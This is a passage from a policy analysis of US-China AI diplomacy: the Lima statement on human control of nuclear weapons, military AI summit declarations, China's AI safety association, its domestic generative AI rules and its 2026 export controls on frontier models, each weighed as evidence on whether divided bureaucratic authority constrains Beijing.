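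The change of administration therefore explains most of the gap between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, since China had no comparable change of leadership and the talks revived after Washington changed its position. The change doesn't explain the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration, and it isn't clear which side was responsible for that delay. Center, who was at the 2024 talks, has doubts about the revival, which he discussed with Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon (2026) in *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, before Xi's visit to Washington that September.

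### How much Geneva can tell us

The Americans did not ask the Chinese delegation for a commitment, so they did not find out whether it could make one. A delegation with full authority from Xi could have made the same protest and left with the same result. Most of the tests that worked for earlier negotiations cannot be applied here, because Chinese agencies had no promise to break and there is no sign that Xi ordered anyone to remove an obstacle. He authorised the talks and the agencies attended, but sending an official to Geneva for a day takes a ministry little effort.

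The list of agencies counts slightly against one version of the view that divided authority is a bargaining tactic. If Chinese diplomats had wanted to blame the CAC or the NDRC for blocking an agreement, they would have been unwise to bring officials from both, because the Americans could have asked them directly. The choice of an America specialist to lead slightly favours the view that the constraint is real, but China could have made the same choice almost as easily if divided authority were a tactic.

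Minutes of the meeting would be far more useful than either readout. If they showed an American asking how the CAC tests models for dangerous capabilities and the CAC's official answering in detail, the complaint about expertise would be much weaker. If they showed that the official wanted to answer but needed permission from several other bodies, that would be some evidence of a real constraint. Without them, the Geneva talks give someone who already favoured either reading little reason to change their mind.

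## Military AI: what leaders affirmed and what diplomats declined to sign

Negotiations over military AI come closer to a proper test than the Geneva talks did, because Washington wanted Beijing to accept a particular sentence. From 2023, American officials tried to get China to say that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi accepted a version of this in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse a summit document in Seoul with a similar clause. The same Chinese bodies had authority over the subject both times, so the difference might show whether China's diplomats lacked the power to agree in Seoul or Beijing objected to the text.

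### From a draft clause to the Lima statement

The wording came from an earlier commitment by the United States, Britain and France to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In February 2023 Washington included it in a draft Political Declaration, a set of non-binding principles on military AI that it wanted other countries to join. It dropped the clause from the version it issued that November. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, as saying the Americans did not want the clause to become a "stumbling block". She did not name the countries that had objected.

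By mid-2023 Sullivan was also publicly calling for nuclear powers to agree to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that Chinese officials had so far refused to discuss limits on their nuclear weapons work. The Americans tried again before Biden met Xi at Woodside in November, and a Hong Kong newspaper reported that the two presidents were about to pledge to keep humans involved. They made no such pledge and left the subject to Sullivan and Wang Yi, who had been meeting quietly since May.

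Lawfare suggests several reasons for China's caution, none of which depends on divided authority. The two governments had hardly discussed military AI with each other. Washington had already made the promise on its own, so it was offering nothing new in return. Chinese leaders may also have valued the idea less because a rival had proposed it, a bias known as reactive devaluation.

In early May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the allies' promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. China's defence ministry did not immediately respond to questions about the request, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*.

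Chinese officials apparently rejected limits on the role of autonomous systems in nuclear launch decisions in Geneva later that month. Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American delegation, told a conference in June that such systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The Washington Times (2024) reports that he also said China disagreed and had rejected such limits in Geneva, but it paraphrases this part and gives no Chinese reason. The Japan Times' account that both sides wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war could still be right if the Chinese officials shared that aim but would not accept the American policy. Because the Americans were not seeking an agreed text, the refusal doesn't show whether the Chinese delegation could have accepted one.

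In July the Foreign Ministry suspended separate talks on nuclear arms to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, according to a history of Biden's China policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But Sullivan and Wang continued to meet, partly to prepare agreements for the two presidents. Xi accepted a sentence about nuclear weapons four months after his diplomats suspended the nuclear talks. Sullivan has written that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, although in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026) he said it took nearly a year, and the Woodside and Lima summits were a year and a day apart.

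There is very little public evidence of the PLA's role in this. In August 2024 Sullivan met General Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, in Beijing. According to the Carnegie history, he was the only senior American official to meet Zhang during Biden's presidency, and they discussed Taiwan, the South China Sea and Russia. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) adds that they reaffirmed the importance of regular military contacts. It is unclear whether they also discussed AI. Xi chairs the commission, so he could accept the sentence on the army's behalf without bringing a general to Lima, and he may or may not have consulted his generals first.

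### What the two governments published about Lima

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also reports that they stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner".

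China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the main Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), at 8:28 the next morning. It includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but not the one on military AI, and it lists only Cai Qi and Wang Yi as attending with Xi. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) came next and made the nuclear sentence more explicit by saying that humans should control the decision "instead of AI". At 12:04 the ministry's spokesperson published a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both sentences.

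The first Chinese readout probably omitted the sentence on military AI because it covered the subject more briefly, not because the army had objected. The Foreign Ministry published the sentence less than four hours later, which it would hardly have done if the army were still objecting. The episode also shows that Chinese diplomats can make statements about military AI once Xi has approved the words.

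Reporters in Lima asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since refusing to sign in Seoul. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he declined to speak for China's decision-making. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today."

### How close the Seoul clause was

The Seoul meeting in September 2024 was the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Nearly 100 countries took part, according to Fortune (2024), and China was among those that did not sign the resulting Blueprint for Action. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately comment.

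The Blueprint's nuclear clause (REAIM, 2024) repeats the American, British and French promise almost word for word, including the phrase about "informing and executing" decisions. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Xi did not agree to the wording his diplomats had declined.

The difference could matter a great deal to an army. Suppose an AI system monitors radar and satellite data, concludes that missiles are approaching, and recommends a response to a commander who has a few minutes to decide. The system is consistent with the Lima statement if the commander makes the choice. Under the Seoul clause, humans would also have to control the analysis behind the recommendation and the critical steps that follow the order. The Washington Times notes that Chinese military writers fear AI could weaken China's nuclear forces, for example by helping an enemy track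 mobile missiles. An army with that fear might want to remain free to use AI for early warning.

The Blueprint's nineteen other paragraphs call for testing protocols, legal reviews, national oversight and exchanges of information between governments, and China could not have endorsed the nuclear clause without the rest. China might have disliked the setting too. It generally wants the United Nations to lead on AI rules, and in Seoul it would have been one signatory among dozens, many of them American allies, whereas in Lima Xi made a joint statement with the American president. Wang was also still negotiating with Sullivan in September, and signing in Seoul would have given away much of what Beijing could offer at the summit.

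The comparison isn't a direct test because the text, the setting and the rank of the person agreeing all changed between September and November. If Chinese diplomats had refused the exact Lima sentence in Seoul and Xi had then accepted it, that would have been good evidence that they lacked authority, though Beijing might still have been saving its agreement for Xi to give in Lima. Russia's opposition to similar language doesn't explain the change, because it also gave Xi a reason to refuse in Lima.

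Woodside is a better comparison in one respect, because Xi attended in person and there was still no agreement, although the Americans wanted much the same promise and Sullivan and Wang had prepared the meeting. The lack of a senior enough Chinese official can't have been the obstacle. Xi may have been unpersuaded, or he may have wanted to hear from the army before deciding. The second explanation would fit the view that divided authority is a real constraint, but no participant has publicly given it as the reason. By Lima, Biden also had only two months left in office, and Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward, so China was making a promise that the Americans might never build on.

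American officials who worked on these summits describe divided authority as a real problem. They told Carnegie that taking a request to Xi could "get things done outside the normal foreign ministry channels". Their main example is cooperation against fentanyl, which required the Ministry of Public Security's help. At Woodside, China agreed to act against companies exporting the drug's ingredients, and Washington lifted sanctions on that ministry's forensic institute. The American team thought its Chinese counterparts needed to show their superiors that they had gained something.

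The fentanyl deal had approval from the top and also benefited the ministry that had to carry it out, so it can't show which mattered more. The nuclear sentence had no known benefit for the PLA. Xi's approval seems to have been enough in that case, but the sentence also required no specific action from the PLA.

### What else each country signed

China's record on other military AI texts is mixed, and so is Washington's more recent record.

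| Text | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | General principles for responsible military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Standards for military AI, without the nuclear clause | Did not join | Wrote it |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Twenty paragraphs, including the broad nuclear clause | Declined | Endorsed |
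| Lima statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | Declined | Declined |

Reuters' coverage from The Hague in 2023 listed China among the signatories. China was therefore willing to endorse a military AI text at a summit outside the United Nations, provided the text was very general. A Reuters report that Dawn published in 2026 appears to leave China out of both of the first two summits, but it describes the two together.

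Washington removed the nuclear clause from the Political Declaration and China still did not join, so that clause cannot have been its only objection. Under the remaining text, armed forces should test their AI systems, review whether they are lawful and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. China has accepted texts that require nothing specific from the PLA and declined those that would have the PLA change or explain its practices. One would expect this pattern if diplomats could not get the PLA's consent, but also if Xi did not want foreigners to have a say in how the PLA uses AI.

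China's choices at the UN General Assembly do not settle whether divided authority is a real constraint. In 2024 China and the United States co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions, as both governments noted in Lima, but those resolutions exclude military uses. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with China among 11 countries abstaining. An ambassador needs only instructions from home to cast a vote, and a vote in favour would not have obliged the PLA to do anything. The abstention therefore looks more like caution about the subject than a sign that China's diplomats lacked authority.

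The A Coruña summit in Spain is a useful check on the argument because the United States, like China, declined to sign its declaration. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first. The Spanish government's list of signatories, in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), later grew to 45, including nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan. RSIS (2026) notes that this was the first document in the series supported by neither China nor the United States.

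The United States had endorsed the two earlier documents but declined to endorse the 2026 one. The obvious change was its president, and hardly anyone would attribute the refusal to the Pentagon losing the power to consent. A government can decline a non-binding text simply because it dislikes it. China may have done the same in Seoul, so a refusal to sign is by itself poor evidence that divided authority is either a real constraint or a bargaining tactic.

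### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed military AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's term for AI. According to AsiaOne, he said such systems should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

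Bessent's three versions differ in meaning. Suppose an officer orders an attack by a thousand drones, which then choose their own targets. A human was involved in starting the operation, so the attack would satisfy his last version. It might break the first, under which humans should be involved in any military decision an AI system makes. Armies that want to use autonomous weapons would care which version the leaders had accepted.

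The Xinhua report that Xiong reproduces is much vaguer and doesn't mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's own proposal, and the only agreement it mentions is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump, in the same report, calls for cooperation in super intelligence, alongside farm products and energy.

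Bessent had some reason to present the conversation as a firm agreement. He had no specific trade results to announce, and he called the exchange one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. As Treasury secretary, he also has no authority over the American armed forces. But he is unlikely to have invented the exchange, since Chinese officials could have contradicted him and the two presidents were due to meet again in December. Xi may have made a general remark about human control, Trump may have agreed and mentioned weapons, and Bessent may have treated this as a deal.

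Xinhua's omission is also weaker evidence than it seems. After Lima, the first Chinese readout left out a sentence on military AI that the Foreign Ministry confirmed later the same morning. A similar statement from the ministry, or preferably from the defence ministry, would settle whether China accepts Bessent's account. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Until Beijing publishes matching language, the Shenzhen agreement is best treated as a US claim about what China promised.

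### Whether these statements commit anyone

In a 2026 briefing, Asia Society called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the United States and China had reached. It is concrete in that it rules out letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which could reportedly launch nuclear missiles automatically if the country's leaders were dead. Giving an AI system that power would clearly break the statement.

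The statement is otherwise thin. It doesn't specify which agencies must act, which weapons or computer systems it covers, or how either side could check on the other. American policy already required human control, and neither government had to cancel a programme or write a new rule to comply. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, but he defended the statement as a first principle on which the two governments could build. Outsiders don't know how China would use AI in nuclear command, so they probably wouldn't find out if it broke the commitment.

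The statement is therefore a commitment only in a weak sense. Xi would lose some credibility if he openly abandoned it, and a Chinese official who proposed automatic launch would now have to argue against the president's public position. But no Chinese agency has been given a task it could fail to carry out, so the statement cannot be used to test whether agencies do what their leaders promise.

Xi's promise in Lima gives optimists only limited reassurance. He could make it on his own authority because keeping it required almost no one's cooperation. A promise to show American officials how the PLA tests its AI systems would require much more cooperation. According to The Washington Times, the Americans hoped to exchange information on testing and to work out a "risk hierarchy" for military AI, a ranking of uses by how dangerous they are. To take part, the PLA would have to decide what to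 reveal and then send people who understood the systems. If Xi ordered that and it still did not happen, it would be much stronger evidence that divided authority is a real constraint than a delay over one sentence is.

The Shenzhen agreement would require more than the Lima statement if Bessent's broadest version were accurate. Every part of the PLA that uses AI would need rules on where a human must step in, and officers would need training in them. China and the United States could each prove that they had accepted the agreement by publishing such rules.

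### Why the PLA stays out of the AI talks

The two armed forces could have discussed military AI in their own meetings. According to the White House readout from Lima, these included defence policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and contacts between regional commanders. The PLA's absence from the AI talks would be unremarkable if it readily discussed the subject elsewhere, but its general record of dialogue with the Americans is poor.

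Much of that record seems to reflect the PLA's own reluctance. American defence officials told Carnegie that in early video calls their Chinese counterparts seemed to be performing for an audience at home. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the top American general repeatedly asked to speak to their counterparts. The Chinese side declined because "the atmosphere wasn't conducive". One theory among those involved was that Chinese officers feared looking weak or ineffective to their leaders if they talked to the Americans and Washington then changed nothing.

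Other evidence points to the leadership. China officially argued that better crisis communication would encourage American forces to take more risks near its coast, and that Washington could reduce the danger by withdrawing them. A national leadership could easily hold this view without pressure from its generals. After the balloon incident, China's leaders cut off civilian channels as well as military ones. Nicholas Burns, then the American ambassador in Beijing, told Carnegie that China "turns access on and off as punishment or reward", and the PLA could not have cut off an ambassador's access by itself.

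The dispute over whom Austin could meet is harder to classify as a constraint or a tactic. He wanted to see both the defence minister and Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, because the minister is outside the chain of command. Beijing insisted on the minister alone. The closest the two sides came to a compromise was a proposal that Austin could see Zhang if he travelled to Beijing, which was unlikely. If China were using divided authority as a tactic, we would expect it to offer only an official who can talk but cannot commit the army. But protocol could also explain the offer, since a defence minister is the natural host for a foreign defence secretary. China let Sullivan see Zhang in 2024, so the leadership could make an exception when it wanted to.

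The best evidence comes from the period after the Woodside summit, because Xi agreed there to restore military contacts. The PLA evidently obeyed, since calls between commanders followed and the defence ministers met in May 2024. But the Pentagon thought the contacts still fell short of what Xi had promised. If divided authority is a real constraint, the PLA would be expected to carry out a leader's order slowly and only in part. US officials would have seen the same behaviour, however, if Xi had wanted only limited contact and the PLA had done as he wished.

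The most plausible answer is that the PLA is reluctant to have contact with Americans and that Xi has mostly been content to let it stay that way. The two causes are hard to separate, because an officer who fears looking weak fears his superiors' reaction, and Xi is the highest of those superiors. Xi could make contact safer for officers by ordering it clearly and repeatedly. He seems to have done so only around summits, which fits the view that he can lift the constraint but seldom chooses to.

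CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which their armed forces plan to cover in a memorandum. The PLA can therefore take part in an arrangement with the Americans when Xi wants one, even though China has long argued that such channels encourage American risk-taking. But the two governments kept this work separate from the AI dialogue and its planned channel for AI incidents. It isn't clear which channel officials would use if an AI system on a Chinese warship made a dangerous mistake.

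Crisis communication would require more of the PLA than the Lima statement did, because officers would have to answer calls at moments when they have usually refused to. A signed memorandum would show only that the two militaries could agree on a text. The PLA's conduct in the next collision or near miss would be more informative, particularly if Xi had publicly ordered it to use the new line. If its officers again failed to answer American calls after such an order, it would be difficult to explain the PLA's absence from the AI talks by Xi's preferences alone.

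## Frontier models: China's safety institute, domestic rules and summit declarations

China makes most of its civilian AI policy for domestic reasons, so this is a good place to look for delays unrelated to foreign bargaining. The record since 2023 is mixed. Chinese agencies spent months of 2024 debating who should run an AI safety institute, and a planned general AI law has stalled, but seven agencies agreed on binding rules for generative AI in about three months.

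### The contest over a safety institute

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. A year later, the United States was preparing to host the first meeting, in San Francisco, of an international network of such institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese scientists and policy experts then pressed the government to create one.

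The idea had some momentum. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, report that Chinese panellists welcomed it at a Beijing conference in June 2024. In July the Party's Central Committee set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", though it didn't mention an institute or say which risks the system should cover. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin publicly called for a Chinese institute that same month, according to Elmgren and Guest, in *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?*

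Then nothing official happened for months. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy were competing for control of the new body. That November, Elmgren and Guest described a similar rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai. Each city had set up a local safety body and wanted it to become the national one. Beijing's body called itself "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute also appeared.

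The San Francisco meeting went ahead without China as a member, although some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. China responded in February 2025, when eight institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris AI summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes under MIIT among the members, but neither of the local bodies that had been competing for the role. The association is not formally part of the government, but Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the NDRC.

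This delay is some evidence that divided authority is a real constraint. Joining the network would have required little of China, since nobody was asking it to limit its models, and some supporters of an institute had access to senior leaders. China still missed the meeting that had prompted the effort.

But Chinese officials also had a good reason to hesitate. Elmgren and Guest point out that it would have been embarrassing to copy a Western institution to join a Western-led club and then not be invited. Kenya and Australia were invited without having institutes, so Washington evidently did not require one of everyone. Beijing could reasonably have suspected that the Americans would find another reason to keep it out. DigiChina considers bureaucratic friction, deliberate exclusion and fear of embarrassment as explanations but does not choose between them.

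A contest to control a new body is also easier to end than a refusal to cooperate, because a senior leader only has to pick a winner, though apparently none did. Singer and colleagues think the network form let the government avoid choosing and kept its options open. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* suggests that the government either hadn't decided on its approach or preferred the status quo. The network form is weak evidence about Chinese politics, because Canada, France and India also spread their institutes' work across existing organisations.

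### What the association can do

CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions with foreign safety institutes and advises the government. In mid-2025 it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Several of its members test models, but as separate institutions.

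The association has become more active since. In July 2025 it held a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, led the launch of new voluntary company commitments. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2025) reports that the head of an NDRC research centre spoke there, which fits what Sheehan heard about the NDRC's role. A year later the association brought together more than 70 people, including members of British and US delegations, for a private discussion of testing and standards. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

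American officials who want to compare testing methods can therefore approach the association. If they want Chinese companies to use those methods, the association can only recommend that to an agency with power over the companies.

### How seven bodies agreed on one rule

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The draft would have required companies to ensure that everything their models generated was true and accurate. If a model produced forbidden content, the company would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. Companies would also have needed a security assessment before offering any service to the public.

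The final version came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. The CAC issued it jointly with six other bodies: the NDRC, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. Its requirements for companies were considerably lighter. They had to take effective measures to improve accuracy but no longer had to guarantee it. The final version also dropped the three-month deadline and required the assessment only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules did not apply to organisations that developed models without offering them to the public in China.

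Singer and colleagues link the softer text, which gave equal weight to development and security, to the leadership's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. Which agency asked for which change is not public. But the agencies reconciled a strict regulator's draft with the new emphasis on growth within a summer. They would probably have taken longer if ministries routinely blocked each other on AI.

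Later rules moved at a similar pace. The CAC proposed compulsory labels for AI-made content in September 2024, and four bodies issued the final measures six months later.

But these rules were relatively easy to agree on. The 2023 measures required each department to supervise generative AI within its existing responsibilities, so none had to give up power. Neither the army nor the Ministry of State Security co-issued them. The speed is good evidence that Chinese agencies can agree on rules for public AI services when the leadership has given a direction. It is much weaker evidence that they could agree on a promise that would require the security ministries to share secret knowledge.

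### A stalled law and a yearly framework

The general AI law has moved much more slowly. China's cabinet put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023 and again in 2024, but the 2025 plan referred only to legislation for the healthy development of AI. China instead added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, and the article took effect in January 2026. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's tighter enforcement to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

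A general AI law is harder to pass than a set of measures because it would probably have to specify who is in charge. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a national AI office in their own model law of August 2023. Existing agencies would have reason to resist such an office, and so would Xi if he prefers to keep authority divided. The law's delay therefore fits both the view that divided authority is a real constraint and the view that Xi divided it deliberately.

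China's lack of a general AI law also has simpler explanations. Leaders who want AI to support growth may not want a broad law, particularly after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. Other governments have struggled with such laws too. The European Union passed one in 2024 but has since postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The US Congress has not passed one.

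The delay would be much stronger evidence of a constraint if Xi had clearly asked for this law. He probably came closest at a Politburo study session in April 2025, where, according to the official account, he called for faster work on AI laws and regulations and for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". The cabinet dropped the draft law from its plan the next month. But ministries could satisfy a request for "laws and regulations" with smaller rules, which they have kept producing.

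The CAC's standards committee, TC260, has updated its AI Safety Governance Framework every September. Version 2.0, from 2025, kept the first version's structure but classified risks more finely and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 warns in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI is beginning to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads. An appendix covers the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions.

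TC260 could probably work this fast because it needed few other agencies to agree. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared the latest version of the framework under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's technical centres. Companies do not have to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising them. China can therefore describe extreme risks quickly, but it has not yet required companies to address them.

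### A binding rule about exports

In October 2026 China did introduce a binding rule that singles out frontier models, but it covers exports. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The public could comment on the list until 15 November, but companies immediately had to start registering the exports it covered.

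The draft contains a working definition of a frontier model. According to Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Biden's 2023 executive order used the same 10²⁶ threshold to decide which developers had to report to the US government. Rong names Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as Chinese models above the parameter threshold.

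Companies must register when they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreign users or pass control of it to a foreign owner. Foreigners can still use Chinese models over the internet. Models already open to everyone are exempt. Caixin (财新网) reports in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that future open releases can get automatic licences.

That exemption suggests that safety was not the main purpose. A developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download, so a government worried mainly about misuse would be especially careful with open releases. The draft does address some dangers. For example, it would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. But it is better suited to keeping valuable technology and data under Chinese control.

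The rule also came into use quickly. Within a week, an account linked to China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations, according to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Beijing had acted almost as decisively over Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, an office of the NDRC prohibited the purchase in April, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over.

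These cases are not purely domestic. The October announcement fell between Xi's visit to Washington and the Shenzhen meeting, so Beijing may have wanted something to bargain with. However, Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Whatever the motive, the agencies were able to define frontier models in numbers, make companies report to the government and stop a large transaction. This counts against any broad claim that divided authority prevents China from controlling its AI companies.

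### Declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

China's record at the four main civilian AI summits depends more on the text than on the rank of the person it sent.

| Summit | Main subject of the declaration | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Serious risks from frontier models | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A network of safety institutes | Did not join | Joined |
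| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Joined | Did not join |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing AI's benefits, with voluntary cooperation on safety | Joined | Joined |

Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI scientist, led China's delegation to Bletchley. China signed the declaration there, recognising that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Wu was evidently senior enough for China to sign, even though his ministry's role in regulation was shrinking.

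Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China in Paris. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping’s Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025) announced that he would attend on Xi's behalf, and Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) shows him in the group photograph. Asia Society says that a vice-minister of science and technology represented China, and a vice-minister may have travelled too. Sheehan suggests a practical reason why China sent someone more senior to Paris than to Bletchley. Chinese leaders thought their invitation to Bletchley had come at the last minute, while France invited them early and at leader level. It is less clear who led the delegations to Seoul and New Delhi.

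The refusal in Seoul is the most interesting case, because China had accepted a similar idea six months earlier. At Bletchley it promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier safety. The Seoul statement called for a network "among key partners", and China may have suspected that it would not be one of them. It also had no institute to put forward. Fear of exclusion would be a concern about Washington's intentions, while the lack of an institute would be a real limit, though one China could easily remove. Neither explanation depends on Chinese diplomats having used their bureaucracy as an excuse.

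Beijing can organise its ministries for its own international projects. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Tanner and colleagues report that a year later 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Four ministries and the NDRC organised the July 2026 World AI Conference with the Shanghai government, and they did not have to merge their powers to do so. The division was still visible at that month's meetings of Asia-Pacific governments in Shanghai, where MIIT, the CAC and the National Data Administration were each due to host a separate event. China seems to find it much easier to add international bodies and meetings than to choose one domestic agency to test frontier models.

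### Unable to test, or unwilling to limit

China has no single, powerful evaluator of frontier models, but it has people who can evaluate them. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, and its 2026 programme includes a test of how independently AI systems write code, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed tests for extreme risks. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to Anthropic's.

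These testers have limits. Singer and colleagues say the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear. CAICT works through an industry alliance, so it depends on companies agreeing to take part. Several people who spoke to Asia Society at the 2026 World AI Conference blamed American chip controls for leaving Chinese developers with too little computing power for safety tests. That may be partly true, but people in the Chinese industry also want the controls lifted.

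There is more evidence that China doesn't yet want to impose strict limits. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that regulators still focus mainly on information and content, and that leading developers treat safety more as compliance than as research. Framework 3.0 makes promoting AI innovation and development the top priority, although it also says development and security deserve equal weight.

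Voluntary promises have also fared poorly. Zhipu AI signed international safety commitments in Seoul, as did MiniMax and 01.AI around the time of the Paris summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that none of the three fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made similar promises at home in December 2024, but DeepSeek was missing from the expanded version in July 2025. No Chinese agency appears to have punished anyone over these commitments.

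The CAC could build compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities from what already exists, but there is no public sign that the leadership has ordered it to. For now, low priority explains the missing limits at least as well as deadlock does. Divided authority would be the obvious explanation if the leadership gave that order and the CAC and MIIT were still arguing a year later over whose results counted.

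Treating limits on frontier AI as a low priority is different from using a bargaining tactic. A government that has chosen not to restrict its developers at home would naturally avoid promising other governments that it will. It would need a pretext, such as divided authority, only if it also wanted them to think it was willing.

### What China could carry out now

A promise about frontier models has several parts, and China's readiness differs a great deal between them.

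| Part of the promise | Who could act now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods for testing models | CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, through the association | Little, if the methods are not secret |
| Register and assess public AI services | CAC | Nothing, for the content risks it already covers |
| Define which models count as frontier | The two ministries behind the export list, or TC260 | One definition for safety purposes |
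| Test public services for dangerous capabilities | CAC, with help from the institutes | A legal duty and a pass mark |
| Check models before open release | No agency with a clear safety duty | A rule and a responsible agency |
| Test models that companies use only internally | No agency with a clear safety duty | A rule and a responsible agency |
| Run secret tests for cyber and weapons risks | No single responsible agency | A link between the institutes and the security ministries |

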